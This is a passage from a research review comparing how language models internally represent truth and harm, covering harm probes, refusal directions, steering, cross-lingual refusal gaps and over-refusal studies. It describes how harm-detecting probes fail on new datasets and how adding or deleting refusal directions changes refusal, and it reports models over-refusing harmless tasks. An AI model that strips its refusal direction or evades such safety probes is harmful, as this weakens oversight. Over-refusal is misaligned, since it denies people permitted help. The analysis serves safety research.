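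But the same broad arrangement was already visible at the first checkpoint, before any training. An untrained network has no concept of privacy or violence, so the initial arrangement must have come from features of the prompts, such as vocabulary, which affect activations even without training. The arrangement changed most between that checkpoint and step 100,000 and was more stable afterwards. Training therefore contributed something, but we can't tell how much from the final cosines.

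### Fifty-five categories and ten harmless prompts

Shah and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that harm has almost no internal divisions. Each of their 55 probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used ten harmful prompts from one category, and all of them used the same ten harmless prompts. The 55 directions had an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, meaning that one component accounted for at least 95% of their energy.

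Sharing the harmless prompts could produce this result even if the categories had nothing in common, and the probes' highest-scoring words suggest that it contributed. Shah and colleagues ran the probes on text from a separate dataset and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several categories. The lists for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) share nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The remaining word is "terrorism" in one list and "hardware" in the other. These look more like words from news reports than signs of harm. The shared direction may partly distinguish ordinary prose from the ten harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chat models.

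The probes' average accuracy of 0.90 is also hard to interpret. Each probe had only 20 prompts, and the test set was 10% of the data, which would be two prompts if the data was split by prompt. The probes were trained on every token, so the data may instead have been split by token. The test tokens would then have come from the same prompts as the training tokens.

On new data, average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65. This test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and 100 school maths problems, so calling everything safe would score 0.5. The fall isn't a clean measure of transfer between kinds of harm, because the test combined all 55 probes by taking their highest score, and the combined probe detected harmful requests much better in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. But in the first and last layers, it tended to call harmful requests safe,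 even though a high score from any one of the 55 probes was enough to flag a request. A direction that represented harm in general should have caught more of them.

Next, Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second set of probes, which were also highly accurate. The second set of directions had an effective rank above 1 at the 95% threshold in every layer, but only 1 at 84%. The researchers suggest that each category has further structure of its own. A simpler explanation is that the first probes were imperfect, as in the experiments on deleting gender. With so few prompts, many unrelated directions can separate the two classes.

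Steering gives better evidence that the main shared component affects the model's behavior. Moving activations away from it made nearly all of the model's responses to 100 harmful requests safe and slightly reduced its accuracy on general knowledge. Deleting the whole subspace raised the share of safe responses only from 89% to 91%.

In the experiment, harmful prompts from all 55 categories differed from ten particular harmless prompts in much the same way, and this difference had some effect on behaviour. This doesn't establish that the common difference was harm, or that harm is unified.

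### Probes that recognize the dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give stronger reasons to distrust harm probes. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts, using the activation at the last token. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

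They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were Dolly (harmless), HarmBench (harmful) and AdvBench (harmful). Accuracy on the two harmful sets ranged from 0% to 43%.

These figures look worse than guessing, but each test set has only one correct label. A probe that called every prompt harmless would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. A shift in all the scores could therefore have ruined the accuracy of a perfectly good direction. Comparing how many prompts the probes flagged in each set shows that this can't be the whole explanation:

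| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTailsEval | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

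In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones at the threshold used, so a better threshold wouldn't have fixed it. The form of the prompts is a likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do well in training and then classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

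Within the original datasets, classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases were almost as accurate as probes. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers of this kind and got accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have succeeded without any representation of harm, though this doesn't prove that they relied on words. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were also 94% to 98% accurate.

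Two further tests examined what the probes had learned. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as harmful. In the second, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their structure but keeping their harmless meaning, and the probes flagged at most about 17% of them. Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" (that is, close a computer program).

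Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their evidence doesn't show this, because form and harm always varied together in the training data, so a probe could fit the data by learning either one. For lie detection, adding examples that separated truth from following instructions produced a much better probe. Using cleaned prompts as harmless training examples might similarly improve harm probes.

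Maruyama and Pace used the same cleaned prompts with their difference-in-means directions and got a more encouraging result. AUROC for distinguishing harmful prompts from cleaned versions with the same structure was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in the untrained model and broadly rose during training. But on ordinary held-out prompts, AUROC was already above 0.9 in the untrained model. The directions therefore seem to have picked up some information about harm that the model had learned, mixed with a lot of information that was already available without training.

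These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A probe trained against Alpaca could score "How to make a bread" lower than the bomb version but still above the threshold for harm. It would then have poor accuracy on cleaned prompts but a good AUROC for telling the two versions apart.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. Evidently they could make the judgment even though the probes had missed it. The question may also have helped them make it, since adding a question to the prompt changed truth directions and sometimes improved their transfer. However, word counts also work well on these original datasets, so the cleaned prompts and the Python question would have been a harder test of whether the models understand harm.

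### Eleven reasons for refusing

Models also refuse harmless requests, for example when a question lacks essential information or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories, six of them about safety. For each category, they compared at least 32 prompts that called for refusal or another form of non-compliance with the same number of ordinary prompts. They used the token immediately before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse.

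They report typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that different refusals have distinct directions. But those figures mostly come from comparing harmful requests with other kinds of request, as a selection from their results shows:

| Two categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes, from one dataset | 0.92 |
| Inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice, from one dataset | 0.73 |
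| General harmful requests, from two different datasets | 0.66 |
| Help with crimes and harmless requests with alarming wording | 0.72 |
| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions for the four harm categories from the SorryBench dataset had cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, averaging 0.81. Their average cosine with the directions for the four categories unrelated to safety was 0.48, close to the 0.5 that a shared set of harmless prompts can produce by itself. The clearest division was therefore between refusing because of harm and refusing for other reasons.

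In some comparisons, the source of the prompts mattered more than the kind of harm. The directions for two broad sets of harmful requests from different datasets had a cosine of 0.66, well below the 0.92 for hate speech and crime within SorryBench. The direction for alarming but harmless requests comes entirely from harmless prompts, yet it is about as close to the direction for help with crimes as the two least similar SorryBench categories are to each other. Part of the apparent common direction for harm could therefore be a direction for frightening words.

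Results for a single kind of harm also vary with the dataset. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on social media posts in four small models in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. The best AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.82 on one dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on another. The first dataset contained more figurative language, and its probes tended to confuse posts about mental health advocacy with signs of distress.

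They also argue that the signal in Gemma-3-4B is spread over many dimensions, because its logistic regression probe worked well while its difference-in-means direction separated the classes comparatively poorly. But as with Vicidomini's results for truth, a gap between the two methods doesn't show that there is more than one direction.

### Different directions with similar effects

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations while a model processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before steering, the model refused half of the prompts in each group. At high strength, every one of the 11 directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe refusal as a single control that all 11 directions adjust.

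At that strength, the comparison can reveal little difference between the directions, because almost any effective one would make the model refuse nearly every request. At lower strengths, where differences are easier to see, the directions had only approximately the same effect. They also produced broadly similar trade-offs between refusing harmful and harmless requests, but most directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for incomplete requests made the model refuse only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, even at the highest strength reported.

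The directions did differ in the wording of the refusals they produced. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made it emphasize that it isn't human, and the SorryBench directions produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect using random directions as a control. They asked Gemma-2-9B questions about its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which it normally declines by describing itself as a language model. When they added a direction from harmful requests, words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused over 80% of the time, but now warned that the information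 could be used to hurt people.

The reverse intervention, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect. It raised the frequency of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The harm direction therefore seems to carry both a signal to refuse and much of the vocabulary of refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova amplified features associated with the harm direction during harmless questions, the model occasionally refused to answer, and in one case called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

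They also report a cosine of 0.25 between their harm and self-reference directions. This estimate is rough because they used only ten training prompts per category. Their classifier's harm direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference-in-means direction from the same prompts, so noise and the choice of method probably account for some of the distance between harm and self-reference.

To check that the neutral prompts hadn't created the separation, Khindkar and Povarova trained a classifier directly on harmful and self-referential requests. It separated them perfectly in cross-validation and placed neutral prompts about halfway between them. This confirms that the categories differ but is little evidence of what they have in common, because a third group equally far from both would also fall halfway between them.

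### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why different directions have similar effects. These are networks trained to express each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B contained 16,384 features per layer.

For each of the 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on prompts the model refused than on ones it answered, then kept the top 1,000. At layer 20, the 11 lists contained only about 1,435 distinct features out of a possible 11,000, and 517 of those were on every list. The number on every list fell with depth, from 591 at layer 9 to 421 at layer 31.

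Automatically generated descriptions of the most widely shared features included harmful content, illegal activity and disinformation. More specialized features responded to harassment, help with crimes, or requests for pictures and audio. Joad and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a core of shared features plus a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects. Adding any of the directions would strengthen much of the core, which would explain why their effects are similar, and the tail would explain how the refusals are worded.

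The overlap is far too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate the size of the core. According to Khindkar and Povarova, the dictionary for layer 20 uses about 91 features for a typical activation. A list of 1,000 therefore includes many features that are rarely active, and these may appear on many lists because few other features were active. Features that respond to anything unlike the ordinary prompts would also be on every list. The descriptions are unstable too, since some shared features seemed to be about harm in the SorryBench data and about the model's abilities elsewhere.

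Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several independent directions can mediate refusal, so a shared effect doesn't require a single direction.

### The same requests in other languages

Translation keeps a request's meaning but changes its form, so it is another way to separate judgment from behaviour. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models the same harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused few harmless requests in any language.

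A difference-in-means direction from the ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. Most AUROCs were above 0.85, including some for languages in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. However, harmful requests scored lower on this direction in these languages, so they were less likely to reach the range in which the models refused.

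One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often improved the threshold. Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier from ten directions from the widely used languages and 32 examples of each class from the new one, and adjusted the model's activations based on the classifier's output. This increased the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in the six languages from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

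The test prompts were translations from the same collection as the training prompts, so shared subjects and style could have helped the direction transfer. Results on two other datasets were mixed. With one example per class, the best classifiers for Gemma had over 90% accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. For Llama, the ten-direction classifier reached only 77% and 71% on the two datasets.

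The title's distinction between representation and action is also less clear than it sounds. Aziz and colleagues read the direction at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse, and adding this direction to the activations makes models refuse more. The lower scores could mean that a model represents the harm but doesn't act on it, or that its tendency to refuse is too weak to change the reply. Applying the reply-inversion test in Swahili might distinguish these explanations. In either case, much the same feature is relevant across languages, which is evidence against dividing harm by the form of a request.

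### Over-refusal

Context seems to matter more when models refuse by mistake. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks involving disturbing text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a dangerous question. For each task, they computed an over-refusal direction from the difference between requests the model refused and requests it answered.

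The over-refusal directions varied from task to task, while the direction for refusing harmful requests stayed much the same. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Wrongly refused requests also clustered with other requests for the same task rather than with harmful ones. The model apparently still represented a translation request as translation, with a small shift towards refusal.

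This fits the distinction between judgment and decision, because the model can refuse a request without judging it harmful. It is weaker evidence that over-refusal has more dimensions. Maskey and colleagues base that claim on the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variance in the activations. But that variance includes every difference between the prompts, including the type of task, which a probe could identify with 99% accuracy by layer 6. Mixing four kinds of harmless task would therefore increase the number of components even if the model refused them all along one direction.

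The results also come from one model, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. A probe could distinguish over-refusal from correct refusal at the first layer, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have relied on superficial differences in the text.

### Divided harm, a shared core, or faulty probes

Differences in form and vocabulary explain the worst failures better than categories of harm, which probably have little to do with them. BeaverTailsEval and HarmBench both cover many kinds of harmful request, including violence and crime, yet probes trained on BeaverTailsEval missed most of HarmBench. If the cause were a separate direction for each category of harm, training on many categories should have helped. Differences in form and vocabulary also explain the high scores in untrained networks.

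The shared core has better support. The directions for the four SorryBench categories have an average cosine of 0.81. In the simple model where each direction has a shared part and a topic part, this means the shared part makes up 81% of each direction's squared length. A probe for one category would then push the average harmful and harmless requests in another category 81% as far apart as that category's own probe would. If activations vary equally in all directions, that should be enough for good transfer. The results across languages also support a shared core. But both sets of activations come from just before the reply, so the shared part may reflect the decision to refuse more than the judgment of harm. Some of it may also reflect the choice of harmless prompts.

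The evidence for divided harm is most relevant at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues found more variation between categories there, and Maruyama and Pace found persistent differences in Olmo, though not specifically at that token. It's reasonable to conclude that different kinds of harmful requests have partly different directions. It's unclear how much of the difference concerns harm and how much reflects topic, such as fraud versus violence. Finding out would require harmless requests nearly identical to the harmful ones in every category, a probe applied to the request before the model's reply is determined, and at least one kind of harm left out of the probe's training data.

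## Comparing truth and harm on equal terms

Truth probes often transfer from cities to Spanish vocabulary, while harm probes can fail on a new set of harmful prompts. These results don't establish that truth is more unified than harm, because the experiments also differ in their prompts, formats, scores and models. Those differences could produce the same gap even if a model represented both concepts in the same way.

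### Prompts

Most truth datasets build true and false statements from one template. Harm datasets usually take harmful prompts from one source and harmless ones from another, so anything that distinguishes the sources also separates the classes. For example, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every harmful prompt in AdvBench ends with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the harmless prompts from Alpaca end with any punctuation. A rule that checks only for final punctuation therefore has an AUROC above 0.99.

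No prompt in HarmBench ends with punctuation. A probe that treated final punctuation as a sign of harm would be almost perfect on familiar data but classify every HarmBench prompt as harmless. This would make it look as if the harms in HarmBench had their own directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes, but subtler differences between sources are harder to remove.

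Truth probes also usually use activations from statements, while harm probes use activations from requests. A statement about Toronto doesn't call for any particular reply, but a request for a phishing email calls for an email, and a request for a poison calls for a recipe. If the activations reflect the reply the model is about to give, the directions for phishing and poisons will differ partly because the replies differ. Format affects truth directions too, since adding a question to the prompt changed them. The last character of that prompt wasn't the cause, because Poulis and colleagues got consistent results after replacing the final colon with a full stop.

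The studies also differ in the range of subjects they cover. Bao and colleagues tested truth directions on six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, while the 55 harm categories of Shah and colleagues include racial hatred, weapons, employment scams and "tax planning". A concept is more likely to look divided when it is tested on a wider range of subjects, and truth probes also transferred poorly once researchers added maths problems and biology questions. Comparing truth across six topics with harm across 55 categories will therefore tend to exaggerate how unified truth is.

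### Activations and scores

Researchers can get very different harm directions from the same requests by reading the activations differently. Llorente-Saguer tried two methods on four small chat models. One took the highest value of each activation entry across the request, and the other took the activation at the last token before the reply. At the same layer, the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.3. That is lower than most of the cosines Joad and colleagues reported between different categories of refusal. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

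Truth studies mostly read the last token of a statement. Shah and colleagues instead trained their harm probes on every token. They used the output of each layer's attention step because it gave 65% accuracy on new data, against 60% for the full activation. Cosines from these studies therefore can't be compared directly. The choice of layer makes comparison harder still, since a layer that suits simple facts may be too early for a harder judgment.

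The choice of score can change how hard a benchmark looks. At the fixed threshold that Wang and colleagues used, their probes missed most of HarmBench. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, then measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Averaged over 12 models, it was 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.979 for HarmBench against XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

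The threshold can't explain all of this gap, so the training data probably also matter. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of direct instructions, so a direction learned from AdvBench could transfer partly through style. Still, a single harm direction works on two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of harm needs its own labels.

A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts when few false positives are allowed. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts, but it caught only 30% of the harmful ones when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless ones. Truth studies that report only AUROC don't show how well their probes would perform at such a low false-positive rate.

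The choice of erasure method can reverse which concept seems to have more directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction and trained a new probe on what remained. With the first way of reading activations, the new probe's AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 across the four chat models, and Llorente-Saguer concluded that the signal was concentrated along one direction. Ying and colleagues removed truth directions one after another and found five that worked across domains. Taken at face value, these results suggest that harm has one dimension and truth has at least five.

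Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means. The theorem behind LEACE implies that this was likely to make the score collapse, no matter how many directions harm had. Ying and colleagues used INLP, which can take many rounds to remove even a simple concept. This difference in method may explain the entire contrast between one dimension and five.

### Base and post-trained models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to compare truth and harm fairly, because it measured both directions in the same models. The study compared base models with their post-trained versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it trained truth probes on the base model's activations and tested them on the chat model's. On each of six topics, accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the chat model itself.

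Adding the chat model's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless prompts in a sample, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the truth direction but changes the refusal direction.

This comparison is between a judgment and a behaviour. Before any steering, the base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts. Du and colleagues computed its "refusal direction" from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, whether or not the model refused them, so the direction may mainly reflect how the two sets of prompts differ.

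The results for judgments of harm look more like those for truth. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer studied, a harm direction from the base model lost at most 0.010 of AUROC on the chat model. In the fourth, Gemma-3, the direction turned by 73 degrees, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 18%. In another set of models, from which developers had removed the refusal direction, harm detection changed by no more than 0.003. Harm probes also fail on models that have had no post-training. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-4b caught 33% of AdvBench's prompts in the base version and 34% in the chat version.

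On the truth side, post-training changed how models represent sycophantic lying. Post-training seems to alter behaviours, such as refusing or flattering, more than the underlying judgments of truth and harm. Researchers who compare truth with refusal mistake this difference between behaviour and judgment for a difference between truth and harm.

### Who decides the label

Whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada is a question of fact, but whether a request for help with tax planning is harmful depends on the policy in force, the person asking and the judge. It also depends on what the label describes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates harmful intent from harmful content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks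 for a summary of a forum thread may intend no harm, but the summary may repeat harassment from the thread. Many datasets give both cases the same kind of label.

People often disagree about some kinds of harm, even when they follow the same written policy. Berlin and Swanda gave three annotators detailed definitions of three categories and 392 conversations from HarmBench. The annotators were not unanimous on 30% of the conversations for non-violent crime, 4% for harassment and 2% for hate speech. Changing the definition could matter even more. When a single language model applied different published definitions, pairs of label sources disagreed on 21% to 59% of conversations for non-violent crime.

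These figures mostly concern which category a request belongs to, and less often whether it is harmful. Some annotators filed a conversation under financial harm, so they didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. HarmBench has no hate speech category, which makes it easy to agree that most of its conversations aren't hate speech. The disagreements still matter for geometry, because comparing the directions for "fraud" and "crime" requires labels that separate the two.

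*DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, measures disagreement about harm itself. Two annotators labelled each of 525 model replies as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 27%. Agreement on 73% sounds respectable, but the annotators called most replies safe, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} \approx \frac{0.73 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.31$$

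A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa across pairs of annotators was also 0.31, and the values ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. A fifth person reviewed the 143 disputed replies and called 57 harmful and 86 safe.

Some requests are clearly safe or clearly harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had two or more people rate each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and most disagreements were only one step apart. A researcher could keep only the requests on which everybody agrees, much as truth datasets avoid controversial claims. Without that filter, harm could seem a more difficult concept than truth only because its examples are more difficult.

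Disagreement between annotators can also create differences between categories. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous policies and genuine differences in values. Random mistakes should affect all categories about equally, but differences in values may affect some more than others. In *DisaBench*, for example, annotators rated harms closest to their own disability as the most serious. If one annotator labels requests about self-harm and another labels requests about fraud, their labels may reflect different standards, and the resulting directions would then differ even in a model with one consistent notion of harm.

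Harm might also be divided for a reason unrelated to noisy labels. Oesterling and colleagues observe that people find it easier to describe what makes a text unsafe than to describe everything that makes it safe. Some of their models of annotators therefore use a list of rules, where breaking any one makes a text unsafe. This definition doesn't determine how a language model represents harm. The model might represent each rule along its own direction, or it could just as well combine them into one signal, much as an annotator does when choosing a single label.

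### Honesty against refusal

The contrast can reverse when we compare traits. Honesty includes refusing to go along with an expert's mistake, and probes trained on factual truth barely detected lies that endorsed such mistakes. Refusal of harmful requests, however, looks remarkably simple.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably, meaning that adding the directions produces the behaviour and deleting them suppresses it. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several distinct directions gave comparable control. Someone comparing refusal with honesty on this evidence could easily conclude that harmlessness is more unified.

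That conclusion would also be premature. Refusal in general contexts was much more complicated, and even five dimensions did not reliably capture it. Joad and colleagues also found that several components of refusal remained after they deleted directions. The honesty failures concern detection, while the refusal results concern control, which only requires a direction to make "I can't help with that" more likely.

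### Harm as a true-or-false question

The concepts also overlap, because "this request is harmful" is itself true or false. Zhao and colleagues came close to using this fact when they asked models whether a request could cause harm. In their test, however, the affirmative answer always went with the harmful request. Adding the opposite claim would separate truth from harm:

| Request | Claim about it | Request harmful? | Claim true? |
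|---|---|---|---|
| Passable banknotes | "This request is harmful" | Yes | Yes |
| Stage money | "This request is harmful" | No | No |
| Passable banknotes | "This request is harmless" | Yes | No |
| Stage money | "This request is harmless" | No | Yes |

A harm direction should score both claims about banknotes above both claims about stage money, while a truth direction should score the two true claims above the two false ones. If a direction learned from statements about cities scored the true claims higher, it would reveal the model's judgments of harm without any labels for harm.

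This seems to be untested, but some results suggest it could work. Probes transferred well between factual and ethical statements, and models were very accurate when asked directly whether prompts were safe. But truth probes did badly when a judgment took several steps, as a judgment of harm might. "True" would also mean true by the model's own standard of harm, so a developer with an unusual policy would have to include that policy in the prompt.

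If the test worked, claims about harm would be one of the domains across which truth is unified, so the claim that truth is unified and harm is divided would need qualifying. The model could still represent different kinds of harm in requests along different directions. It may form a general judgment about harm only when the prompt asks for one.

### A matched test

A fair comparison would hold everything except the concept as constant as possible:

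1. Choose eight truth domains and eight categories of harm. Keep only domains and categories where the model gives the right answer almost every time when asked directly, so that ignorance can't explain a failure.
2. Write 200 minimal pairs for each. Vary length, punctuation, negation and alarming vocabulary independently of the label. For harm, use one written policy and keep the pairs on which several annotators agree.
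3. Put every item in the same template, such as "Consider this text:" followed by the item in quotation marks. Neither a quoted statement nor a quoted request then demands a reply.
4. Read the activation at the closing quotation mark, at every layer.
5. Train the same kinds of probe on seven domains and test them on the eighth, then repeat with each domain left out in turn. Report AUROC and the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.
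6. Compare the directions for single domains, and look for general and specific directions with Stratified INLP. Ying and colleagues suggest using their methods on concepts such as toxicity and intent.
7. Do the same for a neutral property, such as whether a text is about the past or the future, across eight topics. This shows how much directions vary with topic alone.
8. Repeat everything in the base and post-trained versions of several model families, and again with the harmful and harmless requests in the ordinary chat format.

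Two hundred pairs should be enough to compute each direction twice from separate halves, since Llorente-Saguer's difference-in-means directions stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. The halves make it possible to correct cosines for noise. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two estimates for one domain, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the estimates for another, the corrected cosine is

$$\frac{\cos(a_1, b_2)}{\sqrt{\cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(b_1, b_2)}}$$

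The correction could change which concept looks more unified. Suppose two truth domains have a cosine of 0.60 and two harm categories have a cosine of 0.45, so truth looks more unified before the correction. If the two halves of each truth domain have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, and the two halves of each harm category have a cosine of only 0.50, the corrected values are 0.67 for truth and 0.90 for harm.

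The main result would be how much AUROC a probe loses on a domain left out of its training, compared with a probe trained on that domain:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Harm loses much more than truth, in base and post-trained models | Truth is more unified |
| Truth and harm lose about the same | The published contrast comes mainly from differences in method |
| Truth loses more than harm | Harm is more unified |
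| Harm loses more only after post-training, or only in the chat format | The division concerns how the model responds more than how it judges harm |
| Harm loses more than truth, but no more than the neutral property | Harm is no more divided than an ordinary concept, and truth is unusually general |

Comparing eight domains would detect only fairly large differences. If the loss typically varied by 0.05 from one domain to another, the standard error of the difference between truth and harm would be about $0.05\sqrt{2/8} = 0.025$. A difference smaller than roughly 0.05 could then easily be due to chance. Detecting one would require more domains, because adding pairs within the same eight would help little.

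## What the geometry predicts about weak labels

If the matched test showed that truth is more unified than harm, the benefit to someone with imperfect labels would depend on what is wrong with the labels. A shared direction helps most when some domains have no labels, and much less when the labels are wrong.

### Random errors

Take a difference-in-means probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements, and suppose the supervisor mislabels a random fraction $e$ of each. The statements labelled true are then a mixture, with a share $1-e$ of true statements and $e$ of false ones, and the statements labelled false are the reverse. The difference between the two averages is

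$$\left[(1-e)\mu^{+} + e\mu^{-}\right] - \left[(1-e)\mu^{-} + e\mu^{+}\right] = (1-2e)\left(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}\right)$$

When 10% of the labels are wrong, the difference keeps its direction and 80% of its length. Length doesn't affect how a probe ranks statements, so unlimited labels of this kind would give the same AUROC as perfect ones. This is true however many directions a concept has.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that random errors only rescale this kind of classifier. Logistic regression has no such guarantee, and they discuss a two-dimensional example in which random noise reduces it to guessing. A strong penalty on large weights fixes this, because it pushes logistic regression towards difference in means.

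With a limited number of labels, chance variation in the averages also shifts the estimated direction, and shifts it more when the true difference between the averages is smaller. Compensating for an error rate of $e$ takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% errors, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

A shared direction does help here. A thousand labels spread over ten topics would all help to estimate one truth direction, but if ten kinds of harm had unrelated directions, each would get only a hundred labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) derives a similar rule for student models that learn from weaker ones. When the supervisor's errors act as random noise for the student, the error they cause scales with $d_s/N$, where $N$ is the number of weak labels and $d_s$ is the "intrinsic dimension" of the features the student uses for the task. The rule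 supports the argument only loosely, because $d_s$ isn't the number of directions a concept has.

### Systematic errors

Now suppose the supervisor tends to believe false statements that sound technical. Half of the true statements and half of the false ones sound technical. The supervisor labels 40% of the false technical ones as true and makes no other mistakes, so 10% of its labels are wrong.

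Out of 100 statements, the supervisor labels 60 as true, of which 50 really are true and 35 sound technical. Of the 40 it labels false, none are true and 15 sound technical. Let one coordinate be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let another be 1 for technical statements and 0 for plain ones. The difference in means is then

$$\left(\frac{50}{60} - 0,\ \frac{35}{60} - \frac{15}{40}\right) \approx (0.83,\ 0.21),$$

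which is about 14 degrees from the truth direction. If the technical feature is three times as strong, the second number becomes 0.63 and the angle grows to 37 degrees. Had the same ten errors fallen at random among the false statements, the angle would be zero.

Suppose true and false statements are 6 standard deviations apart. The weaker feature turns the learned direction by 14 degrees, and the AUROC stays above 0.99. The stronger feature turns it by 37 degrees. Being true then raises a statement's score by 4.8, but sounding technical raises it by 10.8, so false technical statements outscore true plain ones. These make up a quarter of all true–false pairs, so the AUROC falls to about 0.75.

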